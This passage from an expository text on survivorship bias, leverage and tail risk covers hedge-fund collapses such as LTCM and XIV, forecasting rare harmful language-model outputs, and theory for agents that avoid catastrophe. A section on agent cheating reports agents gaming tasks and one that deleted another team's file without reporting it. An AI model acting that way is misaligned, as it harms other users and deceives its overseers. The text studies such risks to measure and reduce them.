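dollars. Together with the original $w$, the fund now holds $xw$ dollars, exactly enough to pay every buyer. If the event does not occur, the fund keeps all of it. If it does, the fund is left with nothing. The chance of success is $1/x$, the same as a gambler's chance of multiplying a holding by $x$ in a fair game before going broke. The 99/1 strategy is almost exactly this bet, with $x = 1.01$.

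Repeating the bet multiplies the chances of success. The table gives the probability that an imitator gets through the whole period without a crash.

| Excess return per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

In one of Foster and Young's examples, a $100 million fund has a 90 percent chance each year of beating its benchmark by about 11 percentage points and otherwise loses almost everything. Its manager charges the usual hedge fund fees, 2 percent of the assets and 20 percent of the excess return, and expects to collect more than $19 million in five years.

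Deferring the fees doesn't solve the problem, since someone who fakes 3 percent a year for ten years still has a 74 percent chance of being paid at the end. Penalizing failure doesn't solve it either, because any penalty large enough to keep out imitators also keeps out skilled managers. Suppose each manager must deposit 10 dollars and forfeits it if the fund collapses. A manager who can really beat the benchmark by 3 percent a year could have turned those 10 dollars into 13.44 over ten years, measured relative to the benchmark, so the fee must exceed 3.44 dollars to attract them. An imitator wins the fee with probability 0.744 and loses the deposit with probability 0.256, so the imitator also comes out ahead on average if the fee exceeds 3.44 dollars.

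That argument assumes the imitator cares only about expected money. A cautious imitator might stay away, although Foster and Young expect most people to fake at least a small excess return when fees are merely deferred. The published version, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their past returns alone. Deferred bonuses and clawbacks, which let investors recover fees later, work only if investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies. Lo's second fund suggests that even with this access, investors may need expert analysis.

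### The collapse of XIV

XIV, a note issued by the bank Credit Suisse, lost nearly all its value in one afternoon in February 2018. It tracked the inverse of the price of futures on the VIX, an index of how much investors expect the stock market to fluctuate, so it gained value when investors expected calm markets. Its value mostly climbed from 2010 until 2018, apart from sharp drops in 2011, 2015 and 2016, according to the Second Circuit's *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021), a US appeals court ruling that takes its facts from the investors' complaint. On February 5, the S&P 500 fell by about 4 percent. *Inverse VIX ETN Shuts Down* (2018) reports that XIV fell by 96.3 percent that day, from $115.55 to $4.22. Credit Suisse closed it, and investors lost about $1.8 billion.

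Each loss led to further losses. An inverse fund with 100 dollars bets 100 dollars against VIX futures. If their price rises by 10 percent, the fund has 90 dollars left but its bet has grown to 110, so it must buy back 20 dollars' worth of futures. A fund that starts with 100 dollars and doubles the movements of the futures must also buy 20 dollars' worth, because it now has 120 dollars and needs a position of 240, but its position has grown only from 200 to 220. *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (Bank for International Settlements, 2018) describes how both kinds of fund had to buy at the end of the day. Their purchases raised the price, which forced them to buy more. About a quarter of the market changed hands within one minute.

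XIV had traded for about 1,800 days without a collapse. By the rule of three, that record was consistent with a chance of collapse as high as one in 600 per day, or about one collapse every two and a half years. The market had also changed, more than tripling in size between 2011 and 2017. A week before the collapse, Credit Suisse offered another 16 million notes when roughly 11 million were outstanding. The futures rose by nearly 100 percent on February 5, while the complaint alleges that, judging by earlier falls in the stock market, they should have risen by 15 to 25 percent.

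The prospectus warned buyers that "the long term expected value of your ETNs is zero". Many held the notes as long-term bets anyway, and years of gains probably made the warning easy to ignore.

### Choosing learning agents by past reward

A developer who picks agents by their past reward can make the same mistake as these investors. Suppose 500 trading agents earn a safe 0.5 percent a month and another 500 use the 99/1 strategy. After 36 months, about 348 of the second group have had no losses and are ahead of every safe agent. If the developer keeps the best 100, all of them will use the 99/1 strategy, and about 30 will lose everything in the next three years.

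Comparing the group averages would avoid this if the developer counts the failed agents. The safe group gained 20 percent, while the other lost about 0.4 percent. Lo notes that few hedge fund databases keep records of closed funds. Choosing the best survivor adds to the error. Among 30 funds with no skill, the one with the best year has an average Sharpe ratio of 2.04.

Training in a simulator, where failures do no harm, would soon reveal a loss that occurs once in 100 months, but probably not one that occurs once in a million actions. A widely used system may take that many actions in a day. If a language model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of answering any given query dangerously, a test of 1,000 queries will turn up no dangerous answers 99 percent of the time, but a million queries will produce about ten.

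### Forecasting rare behavior

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information from small tests. Instead of recording only whether a query produced a bad answer, they measure its elicitation probability, the chance that the model would give such an answer. Two queries that both produced harmless answers may have chances of one in a thousand and one in a billion. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they study how the highest probability grows as the number of queries $n$ increases. If $Q(n)$ is the level that one query in $n$ exceeds, they find that approximately

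$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

for large $n$, where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the formula's assumption it does so again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

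Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent across all their test sizes. Their method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the probabilities. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, though the answers may not predict what a model would do.

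A factor of ten is a large error, but a pass/fail test of 900 queries that finds no failures doesn't measure how fast the risk grows. The method's bigger weakness is that it assumes future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the source changes, and people who want a harmful answer will adapt their questions to the model. A forecast from ten values can also miss a kind of failure that none of the test queries comes close to triggering.

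Another approach deliberately makes failures more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, samples answers from it and weights each one by how likely the original model is to give it. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the estimated risk is 1 in 100,000. The estimate can be too low if the original model fails in ways that the unsafe version rarely does. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several similar methods, and notes that even OpenAI's simulation of realistic use loses precision once a behavior is rare enough.

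### How often agents cheat

Small tests can miss much more common failures. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

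The lowest cheating rate in the tracker is 0.8 percent of runs, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If runs were independent, a 50-run test of this model would show no cheating about two times in three, since $0.992^{50}$ is 0.67. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case would require 373 runs. At the 8 percent rate of Google's Gemini 4 Neon, a 50-run test would show no cheating less than 2 percent of the time.

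The runs come from 25 different scenarios, however, and Gray Swan averages the rates across them. An average of 0.8 percent could come from a model that cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others. Fifty runs of that scenario would almost certainly reveal the cheating, but testers who ran only the other 24 would never see it. Testing a wider range of situations can therefore be more useful for finding rare failures than repeating the same ones.

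Measured rates also depend on how well testers detect cheating. The UK AI Security Institute treats the rates in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. Results can also differ widely between audits. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3 percent of the logs from a cybersecurity benchmark. For *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and had every run audited, and 37.1 percent of the successful runs involved cheating. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but a developer who relied on the NIST figure would have been badly unprepared for the amount of cheating Kouremetis found.

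## Long-Term Capital Management and other leveraged collapses

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) made money in each of its first four years and lost nearly all its capital in the fifth. John Meriwether, who had led the bond arbitrage group at the bank Salomon Brothers, founded it in 1994. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the 1997 Nobel Prize in economics for their work on option prices. *How to Lose Money in Derivatives* (Lleo and Ziemba, 2014) gives the fund's returns after fees as 19.9 percent in 1994, 42.8 percent in 1995, 40.8 percent in 1996 and 17.1 percent in 1997. At those rates, a dollar invested at the start grew to about $2.82 by the end of 1997 and fell to about $0.24 over the next nine months.

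### Small price gaps and borrowed money

LTCM looked for pairs of similar assets with different prices. For example, investors pay slightly more for the newest 30-year US Treasury bond than for one issued a little earlier, because the newest is easier to sell. A fund can buy the older bond and sell the newer one short, which means selling a borrowed bond. The newer bond will soon stop being the newest, so the two prices should converge. A change in interest rates moves both prices about equally, so it has little effect on the trade's profit.

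The profit on such a convergence trade is tiny. MacKenzie, in *Arbitrage*, a chapter of a 2006 book that draws on interviews with LTCM's partners, reports that the two bonds' yields seldom differed by much more than a tenth of a percentage point. LTCM therefore borrowed heavily. In one trade, it held a $5 billion position with $100 million to $125 million of its own capital and made $35 million within eight months, which was 0.7 percent of the position but about 30 percent of the capital. A 1 percent loss on the position would have cost 40 to 50 percent of the capital.

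*Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999) is the main official account of the collapse. It puts the fund's assets at over $125 billion in August 1998. The fund also held futures, swaps and options with a notional value of over $1.4 trillion. Notional value is the sum used to calculate payments on a contract, so it is much larger than the amount at risk.

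At the end of 1997 LTCM returned 2.7 billion dollars to its investors but apparently kept its positions the same size. The table shows how this affected its leverage, assuming its assets stayed at 125 billion dollars.

| Date | Capital | Assets per dollar of capital |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1997, before the payout | 7.5 billion dollars | 17 |
| Start of 1998 | 4.8 billion dollars | 26 |
| July 31, 1998 | 4.1 billion dollars | 30 |
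| August 31, 1998 | 2.3 billion dollars | 54 |

### A risk model fitted to calm years

LTCM measured its risk by value-at-risk. It estimated from past data how far the price gap in each trade usually moved and how closely the trades moved together. In five years of data, the correlations between trades were typically 0.1 or lower. To be cautious, the partners ran the model with correlations of about 0.3 and raised some volatility estimates. The model then predicted that the fund's value would fluctuate by 14.5 percent a year. The actual figure before the crisis was 11 percent.

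In the crisis, the correlations jumped to about 0.7. If LTCM's 13 major positions were equally risky, a rise in correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 would make the whole portfolio about 1.4 times as volatile. That would raise a typical monthly move from the model's estimate of about 4 percent of capital to about 6 percent, which is far too little to explain the 44 percent LTCM lost in August alone. The individual price gaps must also have moved much further than the model allowed.

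The President's Working Group on Financial Markets blames models built on recent, calmer data for both errors. It adds that LTCM had spread its money across many countries but few strategies. Most of its trades would gain if investors became less worried about risk and lose if they became more worried.

The partners had also tested the portfolio against disasters the model left out, such as a stock-market crash or an Italian default. But they assumed that if price gaps widened, other traders would see a bargain and buy.

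### How the fund ran out of capital

Many of those traders already held the same positions. In July 1998 Salomon's new owner closed its US arbitrage desk and quickly sold the portfolio, which caused losses for everyone with similar trades. On August 17 Russia defaulted on its ruble bonds and devalued the currency. Investors rushed into the safest and most easily sold assets, so the price gaps widened. On August 21 LTCM lost 550 million dollars.

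A highly leveraged fund has to sell a large share of its assets to restore its leverage after a small loss. A fund with 125 billion dollars of assets and 4.8 billion of capital loses 1.25 billion if its assets fall by 1 percent. Its leverage rises from 26 to 35, and the fund must sell about 31 billion dollars of assets, a quarter of its holdings, to bring it back to 26. If those sales push prices down by another 1 percent, it has to sell a quarter of what remains. A fund with leverage of 2, which was more than most hedge funds used, would have to sell only 1 percent of its assets after the first loss.

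LTCM's positions were too large to sell quickly, so its leverage kept rising as its capital shrank. Some positions accounted for well over a tenth of all open contracts in a futures market.

On September 2 Meriwether wrote to investors about the August loss and invited them to put in more money, because the wide price gaps now offered excellent trades. The letter was on the internet within minutes, and traders began to prepare for the fund's collapse. The price of some hurricane bonds that LTCM held, which pay investors for taking on insurers' storm risk, fell by 20 percent that day, although hurricanes had become no more likely.

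Banks that had bought options from LTCM could demand more collateral when the options rose in value. Because the options traded so little, the banks had some freedom to choose the price at which they were valued, and a bank that expected LTCM to fail had a strong incentive to choose a high one. According to MacKenzie, this cost the fund about a billion dollars, nearly half of its September losses.

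On September 23, at talks hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, fourteen banks and securities firms agreed to put about 3.6 billion dollars of their own money into the fund in return for 90 percent ownership. The original investors and partners kept a stake worth about 400 million dollars. Lleo and Ziemba report that most of the price gaps eventually closed and that the rescuers made a profit.

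One of LTCM's trades shows how a correct forecast can still bankrupt a fund. Royal Dutch and Shell shareholders received fixed portions of the same income, yet in 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8 percent more than they should have relative to Shell's. LTCM bet that this premium would shrink. It rose above 17 percent during the 1998 crisis and vanished only in 2001. Suppose a fund bought 100 dollars of Shell, sold 108 dollars of Royal Dutch short, and Shell's price did not change. At a premium of 17 percent, the fund would be down 9 dollars. A fund with 5 dollars of capital would be bankrupt in 1998, while one with 20 dollars could wait until 2001 and make 8 dollars before financing costs.

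### Overbetting or imitation?

Lleo and Ziemba say that LTCM bet more than the Kelly fraction, and they blame overbetting for virtually all such disasters. Ziemba and Thorp had made money from similar trades in Japanese options, using far less leverage.

However, the partners would not have seen the danger by using the Kelly formula. In 1997, LTCM's weakest year before the crisis, the fund earned 17 percent when cash paid about 5 percent. Dividing the 12-point difference by the square of the model's 14.5 percent volatility gives $0.12/0.145^2$, or 5.7. A Kelly bettor who trusted those numbers would have made every position almost six times as large.

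Using the true odds could easily reverse the verdict. LTCM's investors lost about 92 percent of their capital in 1998. A fund that earns 17 percent in ordinary years will shrink in the long run if such losses come more often than once every 17 years. Yet a fund with that risk has a 78 percent chance of avoiding such a loss in its first four years. So the charge of overbetting is probably right, but nobody could have established it from LTCM's record. Lleo and Ziemba's practical advice is more useful. They recommend that funds plan with separate correlations for calm and crisis periods, and keep enough cash to survive the crisis.

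MacKenzie thinks leverage made LTCM's collapse possible but doesn't explain it. In early 1998, the fund's leverage was about the same as the average for the five largest investment banks. He argues that the fund's success had led rivals to copy its trades, knowingly or not, until their holdings formed one huge overlapping portfolio. When some of them sold, prices moved against the others.

He tests this against the simpler explanation that investors fled to safe assets. Swap spreads, the gaps between the fixed rates on interest-rate swaps and government bond yields, should then have widened everywhere. If forced sales by LTCM's imitators also mattered, spreads should have widened most where LTCM had bet they would narrow.

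| Country | LTCM's bet on the swap spread | Rise from June–July to September 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Narrower | 0.40 percentage points |
| United States | Narrower | 0.23 |
| Japan | Roughly neutral | 0.07 |
| France | Wider | 0.06 |

Stock options show a similar pattern. The volatility implied by option prices rose by 7 to 9.5 percentage points for the five stock indices on which LTCM had sold long-term options, but by only 4.7 points for Japan's Nikkei, on which it had not.

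This is good evidence that copying made the crisis worse, though the prices come from LTCM's successor fund, and the countries differed in other ways. MacKenzie's other comparison is weaker. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, investors again moved their money into safer assets, but the successor fund roughly broke even that month. He points out that far less money was then in such trades. The fund also had lower leverage, so Ziemba could cite the same episode as support for his view.

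The odds turned so suddenly because other traders had copied LTCM's positions, but the partners chose how much capital to hold against losses. The comparison with investment banks is a poor excuse, because a bank can draw on other income and sources of cash when a trading desk loses money. If LTCM had kept the $2.7 billion it paid out, then after the same losses it would have had $5 billion at the end of August, and leverage of 25 instead of 54. Lleo and Ziemba call the payout a huge mistake, but admit that the partners might have used the money to take even more risk.

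Risk limits may have added to the selling. A trader told MacKenzie that banks closed positions when a desk hit its value-at-risk limit, even if the trade still looked good. *VAR “not to blame” for 1998 crisis, says leading academic*, an article on Risk.net, reports the economist Philippe Jorion's finding that banks' capital requirements could not have driven the sales, because the rules average value-at-risk over 60 days and so respond slowly. This finding does not rule out a role for the limits that banks set for their own traders.

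### Overbetting without a crowd

The trader Victor Niederhoffer went bust a year before LTCM, and imitators did not contribute to his collapse. According to Lleo and Ziemba, his fund had shrunk from $120 million to $70 million after a bet on Thai shares. It had also sold many options that would pay out if the S&P 500, then around 976, fell below 830 by November 1997. In late October the index dropped by about 10 percent, to 876. The options would still have paid nothing at that level, but frightened investors bid their price up from 60 cents to about $16 within days. Niederhoffer's broker closed the position, which left the fund $20 million in debt. The index recovered within the week, and the options eventually expired worthless.

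Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, defended overbetting in principle. In a Twitter thread in December 2020, he discussed a bet with a 10 percent chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly criterion tells someone with 100,000 dollars to stake about 10,000, but he said he would stake more like 50,000, because his utility was closer to linear than logarithmic. He planned to give his money away, and a charity can put the second billion to nearly as good use as the first. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted him of fraud, including the misuse of customers' deposits. FTX is therefore a poor test of his views on utility, because its customers had not agreed to any bet and taking their deposits would have been fraud whatever his attitude to risk.

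### Three days in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several of the most consistently profitable hedge funds lost money at the same time. They used computer models to buy hundreds of stocks and sell hundreds of others short, so that a rise or fall in the whole market would hardly affect them. The losses began in earnest on Tuesday, August 7, while the stock market as a whole barely moved. By the following week, newspapers were reporting losses of 5 to 30 percent for the month. The finance chief of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If daily returns followed a bell curve, even one move of 8 standard deviations would be unlikely in the history of the universe, so his remark mainly shows that the bell curve was a very poor model of these returns.

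Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it buys stocks that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, taking larger positions in stocks further from the average. It lost heavily on the same days as the funds. They infer that a large fund or bank, perhaps facing losses on mortgage investments, had to sell a similar portfolio in a hurry. The sales hurt every fund with overlapping positions, and some of those funds then cut their own holdings, which spread the losses.

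Prices largely recovered on Friday, which fits forced selling better than a lasting failure of the strategies. Funds that had sold to limit their losses missed part of the recovery.

Competition had been reducing the profits from these strategies for years, and funds had borrowed more to keep their returns up. A fund that doubles its leverage to make up for a halved return loses twice as much from the same price shock. Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, when far less money was in such trades.

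They called their account tentative. Khandani and Lo (2011) later used detailed trading data in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* to trace the trouble to earlier sales, one lasting 45 minutes on August 1 and another lasting all morning on August 6. They also found that market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, temporarily pulled back starting on August 8.

The Treasury basis trade is the closest current counterpart to LTCM's bond trades. A fund buys a Treasury bond and sells a slightly more expensive futures contract on it, and the two prices meet when the contract expires. If the fund makes 20 cents on a 100-dollar bond and borrows 98 dollars of the price, it earns 10 percent on its own 2 dollars. In March 2020, as the pandemic began, price swings led to demands for more collateral, and many funds had to abandon these trades at once. Their sales added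 to the turmoil in the Treasury market, which the Federal Reserve calmed by buying enormous amounts of bonds.

### Why an optimizer finds the errors in its model

Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, points out that LTCM used the same estimates of volatility and correlation to choose its positions and to measure their risk. An optimizer that looks for high returns at low estimated risk will favor trades whose risk is underestimated, and measuring the portfolio's risk with the same estimates cannot reveal the error. Better data would have reduced this problem but not eliminated it.

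Suppose a fund can choose among 100 trades, each with a true volatility of 10 percent, and its volatility estimates are typically off by 2 percentage points. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest of the 100 will be around 5 percent. If the fund picks that trade and sizes it by the Kelly formula, which divides by the square of the volatility, it stakes four times the right amount. In the continuous model, its wealth then shrinks eight times as fast as it would have grown with the right stake.

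Jorion adds that some of LTCM's positions were bets against extreme events, much like selling crash insurance, although recent history made them look like nearly riskless profits.

The optimizer's own bets can also change the odds. At a racetrack, people who bet on the winning horse share the pool. Suppose the pool holds 10,000 dollars, of which 1,000 is on one horse, and the track takes no cut. If the horse wins, it pays 10 dollars per dollar staked, so a bettor who correctly gives it a 15 percent chance expects 1.50 back for each dollar. Under the Kelly formula, a bettor with 18,000 dollars should stake 1,000. But that stake doubles the money on the horse and cuts the payoff to 5.50 dollars, so the bettor gets back 83 cents per dollar on average.

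The racetrack model in *Response to Paul A Samuelson letters and papers* (Ziemba, 2013) avoids this mistake by including the effect of the bettor's own stake on the odds. It can do so because the track displays how much money is on each horse. LTCM would have needed to know how much its rivals had staked on the same trades and how soon they would have to sell.

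## Learning agents that must avoid irreversible mistakes

Banks kept LTCM in business by putting in new money, but no rescue can reverse a catastrophe. A learning agent that could cause a catastrophe must have a high probability of never causing one, however long it runs.

### Survival as a product

Let $e_t$ be the chance of a catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through $T$ rounds is

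$$S_T = (1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_T).$$

An agent that faces a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per round has about a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 rounds. Its designers would have to cut the risk to 1 in a million per round to raise that chance to 99 percent.

The logarithm of $S_T$ is a sum, like log wealth, and survival depends on the total of the risks:

$$1-\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;\le\; S_T \;\le\; \exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\right).$$

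If the total grows without limit, the upper bound falls to zero and a catastrophe is certain. If the total is finite and each risk is below 1, as with risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent has a positive chance of lasting forever.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that may overlook a safety rule during a long task. The risk depends on how many occasions the agent has to break the rule, which may be far fewer than the number of dialogue turns. If a task has 1,000 turns but only 10 such occasions, each with a 1 percent risk, the agent follows the rule throughout about 90 percent of the time. If the risk per occasion never falls below some fixed level, an agent that keeps meeting such occasions will eventually break the rule. Resetting the agent's context or reinforcing the rule can prevent this.

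### Why endless exploration is fatal

Many learning algorithms never stop exploring. A common method picks a random action with probability $1/t$ in round $t$ and otherwise takes the action that looks best. If one of ten actions is fatal, the risk in round $t$ is $1/(10t)$, and the sum of these risks grows without bound, though very slowly. The agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 rounds, 24 percent for a million and 9 percent for ten billion.

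UCB has the same problem. It tries every arm once at the start, so an action that always kills the agent ends the run almost immediately. After that, the number of times it tries an inferior arm grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If each try kills the agent with probability $q$, the chance of surviving $n$ tries is $(1-q)^n$, which goes to zero because $n$ grows without limit. In a survival bandit, by contrast, each pull reduces the agent's reserve by at most one unit, so an agent with some reserve can try a bad arm and survive to use what it learned.

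Exploring less often does not solve the problem. If the agent in the ten-action example explores with probability $1/t^2$, it has an 84 percent chance of surviving forever. But it makes fewer than two exploratory choices in total on average, so it will never try most of the actions.

Cohen and colleagues prove a much more general result about asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually do as well as anyone could from their current position in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never stop trying things. If it gave up on some course of action after $n$ attempts, it would fall short of optimal in an environment that looks exactly like the real one until then but where the next attempt brings the highest reward forever. If one of the things it keeps trying has at least a fixed chance of destroying it each time, the agent will eventually be destroyed.

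The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to earn near-maximal rewards forever. It also allows a second outcome, in which the agent loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world could hardly lose that ability without losing many others.

Exploring at rate $1/t$ is too much for an agent to survive, and it still isn't enough to learn in such general environments, because it can miss effects that appear at ever longer intervals.

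A child who wonders whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, but never tries it, gives up asymptotic optimality. A Bayesian agent can give it up too. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always pays half a point per round. A second action either never pays or starts paying 1 point per round at some unknown time. At a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.50 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99 percent sure that the action never pays. Trying again then has an expected value of at most 0.46, less than the 0.50 from the safe action, so the agent stops trying.

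### Asking a mentor

An agent can also learn about a danger without trying it. In the 2024 model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent sees a new situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never sees how risky its actions were, because people in real life see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

Regret in this model is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, so the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor for help should approach zero. The guarantee only makes the agent nearly as safe as its mentor, and they suggest that people avoid applications for which no safe mentor exists.

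In general, an agent cannot both reliably avoid catastrophe and rarely ask its mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks shrinks toward zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe where the mentor would cause none.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and advice about one section doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are a million rounds and 100,000 sections, and the agent can ask 10,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 90 percent of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. If a wrong action carries an average risk of 2.5 in a million, the agent survives at most about a third of the time. With a trillion rounds, 10 billion sections and 100 million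 questions, and the risk per error reduced in proportion to the size of a section, its chance of survival falls to about 4 in a million.

Both goals become achievable under two conditions. The first is local generalization, which means that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the added risk is at most proportional to how much the two situations differ.

The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. The class of rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some cutoff" has VC dimension 1, because no such rule brakes for a far obstacle and ignores a nearer one. A finite VC dimension is enough if no narrow range of situations comes up far more often than its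 size would suggest. Without that condition, an adversary could keep choosing distances close to the unknown cutoff. The class would then need a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that limits how many mistakes the adversary can force. The Littlestone dimension of the braking rules is infinite.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before the first round, choose a finite set of policies that approximates the whole class, and give each the same weight.
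2. In each round, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability. After an answer, lower the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. In the other rounds, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
4. Find the most similar stored situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it differs by more than a set threshold, ask the mentor and store the answer. Otherwise, take the action.

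The weights limit the number of wrong proposals, and the threshold limits the harm each can do. When one number describes a situation and the agent plays a million rounds, the theory allows on the order of 100 wrong proposals. Each adds a risk of about 1 in 10,000, for a total of about 1 percent. The table shows how these figures change with more features, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

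| Features per situation | Added risk over a million rounds | Rounds in which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |

The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it is of little use for building a self-driving car because a camera image has thousands of features.

### Earning reward as well

Avoiding catastrophe is a modest goal on its own, since a car can do it by never leaving the garage. Plaut and colleagues (2025) also require high reward, in environments where some moves are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. They compare the agent's total reward with what the agent's mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so past errors count against the agent.

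They need almost no new techniques, because the earlier algorithm never observes payoffs. Its guarantee therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including ones that measure whether the agent is still heading for the same states as the mentor. If the agent strays by at most $R$ in total, it loses at most about $R$ times the $T$ rewards available. Since $R$ shrinks as $T$ grows, regret is sublinear.

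Earlier guarantees of this kind, by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues, covered only environments with finitely many states, where an agent with enough time can ask about every state. The new result allows infinitely many, but its bound on regret weakens as the number of features grows. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound after a million rounds is about 3 percent of the possible reward with one feature and 53 percent with ten. The agent must also measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which no current method can do.

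### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses pessimism instead of a measure of similarity. Its agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world. The agent takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold $\beta$, such as 95 percent, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It defers to a mentor if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, or if a randomly sampled model of the world and the mentor suggests that the mentor would do much better. The agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it defers goes to zero.

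The agent also probably never causes an event that has not happened before, even if its designers never described that event. For any such event, the agent considers a doomsday model that matches the true model until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, both models fit the evidence equally well, so the doomsday model's weight stays a fixed fraction $c$ of the true model's. If the agent's set of models includes the doomsday model, the worst-case value of causing the event is zero.

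The danger is that the true model's weight might fall so far that the doomsday model drops out of the set. A martingale argument limits this. The chance that the true model's weight ever falls to a fraction $x$ of its starting value $w$ is at most $x$, just as a Kelly bettor has a chance $x$ of ever falling to that fraction of the starting sum. The chance that the agent ever causes the event first is therefore at most

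$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

This covers the agent's whole life, so the sum of the risks needs no separate check. But it can require extreme pessimism. If the true model starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and $c$ is 1 in 100, a 1 percent limit requires $\beta$ to be 99.99999 percent. The agent's choices could be computed only with a very simple set of models. The theorem also applies equally to harmful and useful novelties, although the agent can still improve on a mentor in familiar ways. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails at random and heads gives a higher reward, the agent learns to favor heads.

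*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) achieves a similar effect more simply. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of $-L$ is possible, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore believes that trying anything new could improve its rewards only slightly but could make them much worse. If its predicted value drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

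Mentors also do all the deliberate exploring. In round $t$, a randomly chosen mentor takes control with probability $t^{-1/3}$ for a spell whose length slowly grows. These probabilities add up to infinity, which would be fatal for an agent that explored on its own among deadly actions. Here the exploration is only as dangerous as the mentors' own behavior, and they need to know just one safe course of action rather than recognize every dangerous one.

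Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret against its best mentor grows roughly like $T^{2/3}$, whereas the 2020 paper gave no rate. Under the published schedule with a discount factor of 0.99, however, mentors would still be in control about 70 percent of the time after a million steps and 4 percent after a trillion.

Both papers compare the agent with its mentors starting from the agent's current state, so their performance results would hold even for an agent that had already crashed. Protection against the crash comes entirely from the separate safety theorems.

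### Learning without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable or too expensive, and methods without one must assume more about the environment. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can decline to act and receive a reward of zero. They assume that its existing policy works in familiar situations and that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar. The agent acts only in a trusted region around the familiar situations, where a mistake does limited harm, and it stops acting in any part of that region where the evidence shows harm. The region is larger when the agent has more rounds left, because it has more time to benefit from what it learns.

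The algorithm's regret is sublinear if the situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If they are all far from anything familiar, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. Acting once might cause a loss larger than all later gains, while never acting might miss a reward in every round. The agent can't learn which is true by declining to act.

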